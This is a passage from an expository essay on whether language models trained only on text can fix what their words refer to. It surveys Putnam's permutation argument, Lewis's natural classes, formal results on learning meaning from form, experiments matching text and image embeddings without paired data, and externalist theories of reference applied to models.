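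Suppose a learner knows these rules and reads millions of game transcripts in which each square has its own arbitrary token, such as k17. (Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT on similar transcripts, but without telling it the rules.) The learner has to work out which token stands for which square.

A square board has eight symmetries: four rotations, counting the one that leaves the board alone, and four reflections. Half of them keep the opening position and its colours:

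| Symmetry | White's d4 and e5 go to | Black's d5 and e4 go to | The first move d3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | d4 and e5 | d5 and e4 | d3 |
| Half turn | e5 and d4 | e4 and d5 | e6 |
| Reflection in the diagonal a1–h8 | d4 and e5 | e4 and d5 | c4 |
| Reflection in the diagonal a8–h1 | e5 and d4 | d5 and e4 | f5 |

The two quarter turns and the left-right and top-bottom reflections all put white discs where black ones should be.

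The rules mention only colours, empty squares and straight lines, and a symmetry of the board maps straight lines to straight lines. So each of the four symmetries in the table turns every legal game into a legal game. If an assignment of tokens to squares makes all the transcripts legal, they remain legal when any of the four symmetries is applied to that assignment. The transcripts therefore fit at least four assignments, and adding more transcripts would not reduce that number. A learner that did not know which colour moves first would be left with at least eight, because the other four symmetries work if the players trade colours.

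The players' habits don't help either. If most games begin with k17, the learner can infer that players favour one opening square, but k17 stands for a different square under each assignment. The learner could use this clue only if it knew from another source where people usually open.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the goal. All four symmetries carry corners to corners, so all four assignments give the corners the same four tokens. An agent that plays by sending tokens to a program can therefore obey "take a corner" under any of them. It could not reliably obey "take the corner nearest the window" from the transcripts alone. If that corner is a1, the transcripts leave two candidate tokens for it, because the half turn exchanges a1 with h8. But if the agent saw someone make a single opening move on the actual board and learned the token for that move, it would know the whole assignment,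 because each of the four symmetries sends an opening move such as d3 to a different square.

The learner in this example already knows that the tokens stand for squares on a board and what a straight line is. Without this knowledge, the permutation argument applies in full, and the tokens could stand for squares scattered at random, with "line" and "corner" reinterpreted to match. Even "take a corner" could then send the agent to the wrong place on a physical board.

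### Adding a constraint to rule out the shuffles

Telling the learner more, even every true sentence, would not settle what its words refer to. Suppose its owner adds that "live" refers to the file that changes every minute. In the example of the three files, exchanging L and O also makes "changes every minute" apply to O, so the new sentence is still true. Putnam makes this reply to philosophers who say that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. Adding their theory to the accepted sentences is "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" can also be reassigned.

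Putnam objects to causal theories that the word "causes" would first need to be attached to one definite relation. This seems too quick, because a defender can say that causation fixes reference whether or not anybody writes a sentence about it. The objection is more convincing as a point about text-only specification, since anything a speaker adds in writing really is more text.

Observation gives an agent something other than text, but Putnam does not think it solves the whole problem. He allows an interpreter to hold fixed what words like "red" and "touches" apply to among all the things that people could ever observe, and argues that the reference of words for unobserved things is still open. This concession is nearly enough for the agent with three files, because it can list the disk.

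The philosopher David Lewis argued that the world rules out most ways of shuffling what words refer to. As Abbott and Hauser quote him, "Only an elite minority are carved at the joints", meaning that few classes of things have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences. Lewis held that only these classes are eligible as referents, and that eligibility comes in degrees. On his view, "cat" refers to the class of cats and not to a class that contains cherries in some situations and cats in others, even if every sentence would stay true under both readings.

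As van Fraassen explains it, Lewis considered the view that words refer to whatever would make the speaker's total theory of the world true. On that view, Putnam's reasoning implies that almost any consistent theory is true, provided the world contains enough things. Lewis found it incredible that a theory could not be false, however unlucky its makers were. He concluded that something besides the speaker's beliefs and intentions must constrain reference, and he proposed natural classes.

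Van Fraassen thinks no such metaphysics is necessary, because English speakers can reject the shuffled interpretation simply for not assigning cats to "cat". He says the argument creates a difficulty only for people studying a foreign language, such as anthropologists who have only recordings of it, and he considers it obvious that they could not find a unique translation. Putnam reaches a similar view of his own language. He never believed that "cat" might refer to dogs, and he attributes the puzzle to the assumption that people know everything about how to use their language and still have to find an interpretation for it.

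A text-only learner starts out much like van Fraassen's anthropologists. English may become its own language by the end of training, and it can then say, as anyone can, that "cat" refers to cats. But this sentence stays true however the referents of words are shuffled, so it gives the person who wrote the instruction no evidence that the machine's word "cat" refers to the same things as theirs.

Lewis's proposal would help such a learner if natural classes attract reference, or if learners simply tend to prefer them. Guerzhoy's octopus, which keeps the simplest theory that fits its messages, relies on such a preference. The later idea of natural latents is an attempt to specify which features of the world different learners should settle on. However, the philosopher David Chalmers, who finds Lewis's proposal interesting, sees little reason to accept the versions on which factors in the world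 fix reference largely independently of the speaker's mind. Someone who accepts that some classes are more natural than others also has to say how much weight naturalness carries relative to the way people use a word. Critics have argued that natural classes would attract reference so weakly that it is simpler to suppose they do not attract it at all.

Naturalness also cannot break a tie between symmetrical alternatives. The four assignments in Othello give the tokens equally natural referents, because a1 is as natural as h8. And the most natural referent may be the wrong one, because many goals concern properties that people care about for their own reasons. If "well" means whatever the patient would call a decent life, steady readings on the monitor may form a more natural class than decent lives do.

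Putnam had earlier helped develop a different kind of answer, that a word's reference depends partly on its history and surroundings. He drew this conclusion from his Twin Earth thought experiment. This answer concerns facts about the learner rather than the relations among the learner's words.

### What true assertions reveal

Mathematical work on language models addresses a narrower question than Putnam's, namely which relations a learner could recover from text in the first place. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examine the unit tests that Bender and Koller had conceded might teach a learner what Java code means. They imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and that always gets the right answer. No real body of code would provide this much information,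 so a learner with ordinary text and only this kind of clue cannot do anything that the imagined learner cannot.

The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that a second program, without access to the answers, can tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the language.

Emulation is provably possible for languages that are strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Arithmetic is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first match. It represents the target expression by the position of that string in the order. Two expressions, such as "2+6" and "8", get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

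The numbers show which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. If the expressions named files, the learner would know that "the file Ann saved" and "the largest file" are the same file, but might not know which file it is. Merrill and colleagues accept this, writing that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the real world, then an ungrounded system cannot, in a direct sense, understand it.

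Their second theorem gives a family of languages for which even emulation is impossible. Each language has a fixed hidden number M, which may be any natural number or infinity, and contains short programs that check whether some number n is less than M. The learner has to determine in which contexts the check has the same value as "True".

Suppose that M is infinite. The learner queries a finite list of values of n, and the answer is always that the check equals "True". If the largest n on the list was 1,000, the answers would have been the same had M been 1,001, so the learner must represent the expressions identically in both languages. But for n = 2,000 the check is true in one language and false in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. No choice of queries avoids this, because every finite list has a largest number.

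The theorem requires perfect emulation over an unlimited range. If n has an upper limit, the learner can repeatedly halve the range to find M, or establish that M exceeds the limit, with a modest number of questions. The theorem also probably does not show a weakness specific to text. A learner that ran the programs and watched their output would receive the same finite list of answers, and it would fail in the same way unless it could look up M.

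Merrill and colleagues expect natural languages to be harder than code, but they do not claim to have proved anything about them. A follow-up paper, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), found that existing kinds of language model can emulate the meaning of synthetic languages. It also proved that sentences about what people believe keep natural language from being strongly transparent. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, so one expression cannot always replace the other even though both refer to Venus.

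### Entailment in the probabilities of sentences

Ordinary prose contains few explicit statements that two expressions are equal, but people choose what to say next partly based on what is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) shows how these choices could reveal entailment. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every possible state of the world in which x is true.

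They begin with an artificial speaker who picks at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences that he or she believes. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) = p(xx)

A speaker who believes n sentences, including x, has a 1/n² chance of saying x and then repeating it. The chance of saying x and then y is also 1/n² if the speaker believes y, and zero otherwise. Averaged over all speakers, p(xx) is therefore larger than p(xy) if any speaker could believe x but not y, and equal to it if none could. The proof assumes that every possible state of belief has a nonzero probability.

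Real people do not talk like this, so the paper moves to speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought cooperative speakers do. The probability of a text then rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with its cost, for example its length. For these speakers, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, the equation holds when adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

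The result requires a language model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, and speakers whose listeners take in everything the first time, so that repetition never helps. The model must also give good estimates for texts that hardly anyone produces, such as the same sentence twice in a row. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text a learner would need if it estimated probabilities only by counting. For four-word sentences, it would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and for ten-word sentences about ten million times more. A neural network can generalise beyond counting, but they doubted that the models of the time would estimate rare texts well enough.

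Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers tried the test on actual models. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covered models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and used several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed pairs from others well above chance, though far from perfectly, and better language models tended to do better on the general collections. But the test mostly worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. According to the theory, speakers should avoid sentences that follow from what they have just said, whereas the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than the others. The predicted direction worked better for some constructions, including sentences with "and" and "or".

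This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce perhaps one such sentence in 100,000. So the probabilities carry information about entailment, as the 2022 paper predicted, but in most of the cases tested they don't carry it in the way the paper described.

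Even a perfect test of this kind would not solve Putnam's problem, because shuffling the things in the world does not change which sentences entail which. The simulation in the 2022 paper, for example, has three possible states of the world and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of states. A learner that recovered every entailment would know which utterances are true in only one state and how the others combine them. It could still match the utterances to the states in six ways, as with the names of the three files, and would need some information about the states themselves to choose among the six.

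## Matching words to perceptions without paired examples

Several groups have since tried something close to Bender and Koller's photograph test, in which nothing connects the text to the pictures. Unlike the text-only learners discussed so far, the learners in these experiments have pictures as well as words, but no record of which words go with which pictures. The experiments measure how much of that matching the learners can recover.

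### Comparing two sets of distances

These experiments start with two encoders, one trained only on text and the other only on images. An encoder is a network that turns each input into a vector, called an embedding, so that inputs the network treats as alike get vectors that lie close together. The two encoders have unrelated coordinates, so researchers can't compare a text vector directly with an image vector, but they can compare the distances between text vectors with the distances between image vectors.

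Take three words and three piles of photographs, with invented distances:

| Words | Distance | Piles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | A–B | 3 |
| dog–plane | 7 | B–C | 6 |
| cat–plane | 9 | A–C | 9 |

If cat is A, dog is B and plane is C, the squared differences between the distances add up to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Swapping cat and dog gives 14, and the other four matchings give between 32 and 86, so the first wins. In general, the search is for the matching π that makes

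Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ₍ᵢ₎π₍ⱼ₎)²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs of piles, Xᵢⱼ is the distance between piles i and j, and Yπ₍ᵢ₎π₍ⱼ₎ is the distance between the words matched to them. Ten items allow 3,628,800 matchings, which a computer can check one by one. With many more items it has to take shortcuts, and it may get stuck on a poor match.

Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs doesn't defeat this search, because the search keeps the relation's meaning fixed. It assumes that closeness among text vectors corresponds to closeness among image vectors, just as matching names to files assumes we already know what "older than" means. The only remaining problem is symmetry in the distances. If cats and dogs were equally far from planes, we couldn't use the table to tell them apart.

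### From one language to another

Researchers first used this idea on pairs of languages. Word embeddings learned separately from English and from another language often have nearly the same shape, so rotating one set roughly aligns it with the other. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues found such rotations without a dictionary. They trained a network to tell the rotated vectors of one language from the vectors of the other, and adjusted the rotation until the network could no longer do so. Other groups searched for the word pairs and the rotation together. These methods could fail even where a good rotation existed.

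Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the approach from words to whole passages. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors of one text encoder into those of another. They trained it on two sets of a million passages each, with no passage in both. For encoders built on unrelated base networks, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Training was unreliable, however. Only three of 15 runs for one such pair reached 80 per cent accuracy, and the main results come from the best of several starts.

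This result doesn't depend on hidden pairs, but both encoders learned from English text and both sets of passages came from the same source. The result shows that different networks arrange English in similar ways, though each arrangement has been compared only with another arrangement of text.

Bender and Koller conceded that it would seem to count against their argument if a system could translate as accurately without paired examples as with them. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) come close to this result on the easier task of ranking candidate translations. They fitted a map between 30,000 English sentences from TED talks and 30,000 Chinese sentences that were not translations of them. On test sentences, the map ranked the correct Chinese sentence first 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for a map fitted to true translations.

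Picking a translation from a list is easier than writing one, and both halves came from talks on the same range of topics. Bender and Koller can also argue again that translating may not require understanding. English and Chinese speakers talk about much the same world, so the patterns in their sentences could match even if a learner did not know what either language was about. Pictures are a better test because a camera's output depends on what is in front of it.

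### From words to pictures

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested combinations of 32 image models and 27 language models. For ten kinds of object, such as cats and planes, they averaged the vectors of all the pictures of each kind, averaged the vectors of several phrases naming it, and searched for the best matching between the two sets of averages. Most combinations beat the 10 per cent accuracy expected by chance. The best image model, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on one set of pictures and 100 per cent on another.

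Some of the image models were trained using language, CLIP with captions and DeiT with category labels. DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone, so captions cannot explain its scores. But the experimenters sorted the pictures by category before averaging them, which required knowing each picture's category. For matchings with more than ten categories, they also used the true pairing to select categories that matched well.

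In a stricter version, a program grouped the pictures into ten clusters without seeing any labels, and the search matched the clusters to the ten words. The best combination gave the right word to 51.1 per cent of the pictures. The pictures no longer had to be sorted beforehand, but the experimenters still supplied exactly the ten words that applied.

A second paper by Schnaus, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), drops the categories and matches individual pictures to individual captions. The method first divides each set into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by how they relate to one another. It then alternates between assigning pictures to captions and adjusting a rotation to fit the assignments. The pictures came from one half of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and the captions from the other half, so no picture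 had its own caption in the data.

The score is the share of captions that end up closer to a picture than its true caption, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average across 21 combinations of encoders was 0.154, meaning that about 154 of every 1,000 captions ranked ahead of the right one. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scores 0.0006. The unpaired match usually gets the type of scene and the broad kind of object right but misses the details.

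Two halves of one collection contain similar proportions of subjects such as kitchens and surfers, which might help the search. The team therefore also matched COCO pictures to captions from another collection, the Stanford paragraphs, and the average error rose only to 0.236. They take this small increase as evidence against a hidden pairing. The control is weaker than it seems, because the Stanford paragraphs describe photographs drawn largely from COCO, and some may describe the same pictures that are in the other set.

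Another possible leak on the text side is the training data for MPNet, one of the three text encoders. The published data include pairs of captions that different people wrote for the same COCO photograph. An encoder can learn from such pairs which descriptions fit the same scene, and that information came from people looking at pictures. This cannot explain all of the matching, because DINOv2 also matched well with Qwen3-8B, a general language model that takes only text. That combination correctly named 79.6 per cent of the pictures in a standard ten-category set.

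*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), however, reports that three methods for matching without pairs did little better than chance on Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs. The paper concludes that a handful of true pairs is necessary. Part of the explanation, according to Schnaus and colleagues, is that the search achieves almost nothing from a random start and has to begin from the matched clusters. Yin and colleagues found that even with that start, the search failed in 68 of 105 attempts on COCO, where they counted any error above 0.05 as a failure.

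Pooling the vectors from different encoders removed the failures. All the image encoders process the same pictures and all the text encoders process the same sentences, so the vectors for each item can be combined before pictures are compared with text. A single search then connects the two combined spaces. The table shows the average errors.

| What was matched | One pair of encoders at a time | Pooled encoders | Fitted to true pairs |
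|---|---|---|---|
| COCO pictures and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| English and Chinese sentences | 0.277 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| X-rays and other medical scans, with captions | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Molecules and descriptions | 0.510 | 0.524 | 0.056 |

Pooling comes close to the results from true pairs on everyday photographs, although MPNet is in the pool and may have helped every combination. On the scans and molecules, pooling does no better than guessing. The last column shows that a usable map exists in both cases, but even a perfect search would return a wrong one, because the search criterion scores wrong maps higher than the maps fitted to true pairs.

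A learner could not easily notice this by itself. Schnaus and colleagues report that they cannot reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to match, because the usual measures of similarity need pairs. Yin and colleagues partly remedy this by checking whether maps fitted with other encoders choose the same matches. On the scans and molecules, the maps agreed barely more than random ones would, which is a reason not to trust them. But a cut-off for agreement chosen on COCO rejected 13 of 20 good maps on other photographs.

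A few true pairs make a large difference. With 20 pairs, the 2026 method of Schnaus and colleagues named pictures at least as well as five of seven competing methods did with 1,000. Someone instructing an agent can point out 20 things with little effort.

Nobody has passed the photograph test as Bender and Koller described it. Yin and colleagues' pooled method ranked a correct caption first for 22 per cent of test pictures from Flickr30k, compared with 36 per cent with true pairs. Finding a caption about dogs is also much easier than counting the jumping dogs in a picture, which the test requires. The experiments used descriptions of photographs, whereas Bender and Koller imagined English text in general. Still, Bender and Koller expected that a learner not shown how text and pictures connect would have no basis for matching them, and for ordinary scenes that was wrong. The results don't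 refute their broader claim that text alone cannot supply referents, because the pictures supplied part of what was needed.

### How similar the two arrangements are

Matching without paired examples works only if networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text represent the relationships between things in similar ways. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that as networks grow and train on more data, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's comparison of what people perceive to shadows on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

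Huh and colleagues compared image and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They listed each picture's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures in an image model, and each caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions in a language model, then counted how many appeared on both lists. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with the image model. The researchers used the pairing of pictures and captions only to compute the score, so it could not have produced the similarity. But others have criticised the way they measured similarity.

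Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Longer vectors give more room for chance resemblance, and deeper networks have more layers from which to pick the best-matching pair. Their correction shuffles the pairing many times and counts only similarity above what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Different networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not tend to match.

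Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be any other cars, because the set contains nothing closer. With millions to choose from, the image model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

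Some decline is unsurprising, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. The overlap between pictures and text also stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did. Image and language models thus match on broad categories but differ on detail.

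The gap does not seem to come from short captions. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, and adding words stopped helping at 100 to 250. Newer language models did not close the gap either. Coarse agreement would let an agent connect "hospital ward" to pictures of wards. But it would be little help in telling a sleeping patient from an unconscious one, and the goal "keep the patient well" depends on such distinctions.

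### What language alone conveys about appearance

A learner that has only text can still pick up a good deal about how things look. Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), compared the similarities between colour words in text-only models with the similarities people see between the colours themselves. The two matched better than chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

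Text also contains something close to paired examples for colour. Web pages define lavender as E6E6FA, a code for the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should emit. A model that has read enough of these pages has seen colour names beside the kind of numbers that make up a digital image. Text may contain similar pairs for shapes. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues had language models write programs that draw objects and scenes, and many of the drawings were recognisable. But the models may have learned some shapes from published drawing programs with comments that name what each part depicts, which are a kind of labelled picture written in code.

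This kind of knowledge has limits. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated several thousand words. Agreement was good for features such as how pleasant a thing is, weaker for sensory features, and weakest for features involving movement, such as how much a person uses their hands or feet with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features, which suggests that the images added something the text had not. Hidden pairing would, if anything, inflate the models' agreement with people, so it does not explain the weak agreement on sensory and movement features.

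People blind from birth are a natural comparison. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises evidence that what blind people have learned through language about how animals look agrees with what sighted people know on most dimensions, but not on colour. In the main study, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour.

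Blind and sighted people disagreed most about the animals' colour, the feature sighted people find easiest to describe. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that the blind participants were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. In later work from Bedny's group, blind and sighted people gave similar answers about objects' colours and the reasons for them. Both groups said, for example, that two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars.

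These findings show that a person can learn a lot about appearance without seeing, but they do not show that text is enough. A blind child handles cups and cats, and talks about them with people in the same room. Touch gives a good idea of shape and texture but none of colour, so learning about colour comes closest to the situation of a text-only learner. Even with colour, a blind learner already has many words tied to things in other ways. Harnad's scheme allows new words to be learned from words already grounded, as his zebra example shows.

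### From a match to reference

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) argues that language models can refer. People have extracted bilingual dictionaries from pairs of language models without paired examples. Søgaard says this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to one another, so he concludes that they learned something more.

The first premise looks false. Suppose one model contains only relations among English words and another contains only relations among Chinese words. If the relations are similar enough, a search can align them and produce a dictionary, even if neither model has any connection to the things the words refer to, such as horses. Matching words to pictures gives better support, because an image encoder's vectors for pictures of horses depend on light from actual horses.

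Søgaard claims evidence only for weak referential semantics, in which words connect to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model. He distinguishes this from strong referential semantics, in which words connect to the world itself. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, linking one representation to another is not enough for referential grounding.

Søgaard also answers an objection by the mathematician Max Newman, who pointed out in 1928 that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, so sharing a structure is trivial. Søgaard replies that a network's distances are fixed in advance, so nobody can rearrange them to produce a match. This seems right, because a perfect score between two independently trained networks is not trivial. A random matching would get all ten categories correct about once in 3.6 million tries.

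The harder objection is that a model does not have a mapping just because someone could recover it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires that a system *use* the correspondence between its internal states and the world, and that the correspondence directly explain the system's success. Søgaard thinks language models meet this condition because they use relations among their vectors to draw inferences, and because models perform better when their vectors more closely match those of other languages or stored knowledge. Frances Egan has objected that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on which explanation people find simplest, and that it would be odd for reference to depend on this.

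Even if Shea's condition is the right one, the matching experiments do not show that the language model meets it. The experimenters supplied the photographs, the image encoder and the search, and they did not change the language model. The combined system can apply words to new pictures, so it is reasonable to say that this system uses the match. An agent with a camera might carry out such a search itself. But a language model that has never had access to an image uses relations among its own vectors, and it would use them in the same way if no photographs existed.

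The medical scans also pose a problem for the view that the best match settles what words stand for. In that case, a wrong match scored better on the search criterion than the one fitted to true pairs. If the best-scoring match fixed reference, a caption would be about some other patient's scan. Søgaard could reply that the right match would score best on a better measure of structure. But a radiologist's caption is about a particular scan because the radiologist was looking at it when writing, and it would still be about that scan even if another scored better on every measure of structure. Søgaard accepts that such outside facts help to fix reference, especially for names.

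## Reference through the history of words and the history of training

A radiologist's caption is about the scan she was looking at, even if its wording fits another scan better. Externalists generalise this point, holding that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the speaker got the word. If they are right, a text-only learner's words might refer to things even though the learner could never work out from its text which things they are. This reference could come from the history of the words, which were passed on by people who dealt with the things they were talking about. It could also come from the history of the learner's training, which strengthened some of its internal states and weakened others.

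### How a name reaches people who know almost nothing about its bearer

On an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued against this in *Naming and Necessity*. In his account, someone first fixes what a name refers to, as parents do when they name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. A speaker far along the chain may know only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. The speaker still refers to Feynman when using his name, because the chain leads back to him.

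Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a logic student. All he knows about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from one false sentence, which credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, a result Kurt Gödel proved. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's description, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel, and what he said would be true.

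Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment extends the point from people to substances. Twin Earth is like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water", and nobody could tell the liquids apart. Yet even then, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people in each place have used it for. Chemists later discover what the word already referred to.

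Putnam also observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" must still refer to beeches. It does so partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts about which trees are beeches.

History would also rule out the shuffled meanings in the example of the three files. "Live" stands for the live database because people have used it that way, even though every sentence would stay true if the database and the old backup were swapped. But while this history settles what the word stands for, it doesn't give a learner any way to find out.

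### Whether a language model can join the chain

Bender and Koller argued that a learner given only form cannot learn meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model's training text is more than form, because its words have a history of use that connects them to things. If a model trains on the sentence that misled Luke and then repeats it, the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. The model need not have met Peano or know anything true about him, because Luke refers to him without either.

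They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think the question is whether a model belongs to a speech community as Luke does, and they consider its ordinary use of language some evidence that it does. They compare the model to Izzy, an imaginary man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with others only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" would refer to coconuts, even though the octopus still could not pick one out on the beach.

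Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Kripke required more than a causal chain. On Kripke's account, people must intend, when they pick up a name, to use it to refer to whatever its previous user referred to. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has the right causal connection to the emperor but is not referring to him. If models have no intentions, they do not meet Kripke's condition.

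Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this. They think any intention the chain requires must be very slight, because small children use names successfully without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even such a slight intention.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use still refer. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses cannot each require an intention to use the name as other people do. The speaker only needs to have no intention of using it differently, and a system without intentions meets that condition.

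Learning a name requires something that keeps the new use in line with the old. For people, this is the intention to refer to the same thing as the speaker they learned the name from. Kripke included this condition to exclude cases such as someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. Koch argues that training fills this role for a language model, because pretraining makes the model use words as its training text uses them. A system built to reproduce established usage does not give a name a new referent as the aardvark's owner does. Koch accepts that this depends on how developers train models. Someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

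Koch also notes that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message. For instructions, this source matters more than the training text. If an administrator types "delete march.bak", the agent gets the name directly from someone who uses it for a particular file. Whatever the name refers to in the agent's reply, the name need not have appeared in the training text.

### Why history does not settle everything

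Ostertag's other objection is that a causal history leads back to too many things. The history of "water" includes H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than to XYZ. But every sample of water people have named also contains oxygen, so the history cannot explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen.

Ostertag concludes that deference to chemists does not fill the gap, because speakers would need to know which of the chemists' uses to follow, and a theory that appeals only to history cannot explain how they know this. On the deference proposal, ordinary speakers mean by "water" whatever chemists mean, and chemists apply the word to pure samples of H₂O but not to pure samples of oxygen. However, chemists also use the word when they ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure. Their standards vary even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm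 water bath will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effects of different isotopes may not.

This objection applies to people as much as to models, so it does not show that Luke can refer and a model cannot. It shows that people who introduce a word contribute something besides being near the thing, such as an interest in a liquid they can drink and wash in. A model trained on their text may not have to repeat that contribution, just as Luke did not have to name Peano. The objection about intentions is therefore the more serious one for models, and Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have the right intentions or if the chain does not require them.

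The trouble with oxygen matters for goals, though. People have mostly called patients "well" when they had normal readings, felt no pain and were content with their lives. These properties usually occur together, so the word's history connects it to all of them. Koch extends his argument from names to what he calls paradigm terms, such as "gold", "tiger" and "money", which people introduce by pointing to samples and which apply to anything of the same type. The extension works only if the samples share a fairly objective type, and it is doubtful that the patients people have called "well" do.

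### Names that have no history

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty copier. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) calls this derivative reference, because it depends on an original that a person wrote. The paper asks whether everything a language model writes could refer in this way.

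New sentences are a difficulty because there is no original to copy. A program that draws single words at random from a corpus would copy words that refer, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be an accident, like one blown into sand by the wind. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model is different because it produces intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would almost certainly produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Its words can therefore inherit their reference, and its sentences can inherit the way people put words together.

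New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give only true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so there was no chain to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might have given the name its referent:

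| Whose intentions | Why Lederman and Mahowald are unconvinced |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in posttraining | A model without that training could probably do the task about as well |
| The model's developers | The same model would refer just as well if they had built it only to measure the probabilities of sentences |
| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt, and the name would still refer to Robespierre |
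| The reader | A reader can also make sense of marks left by the wind, which do not refer to anything |

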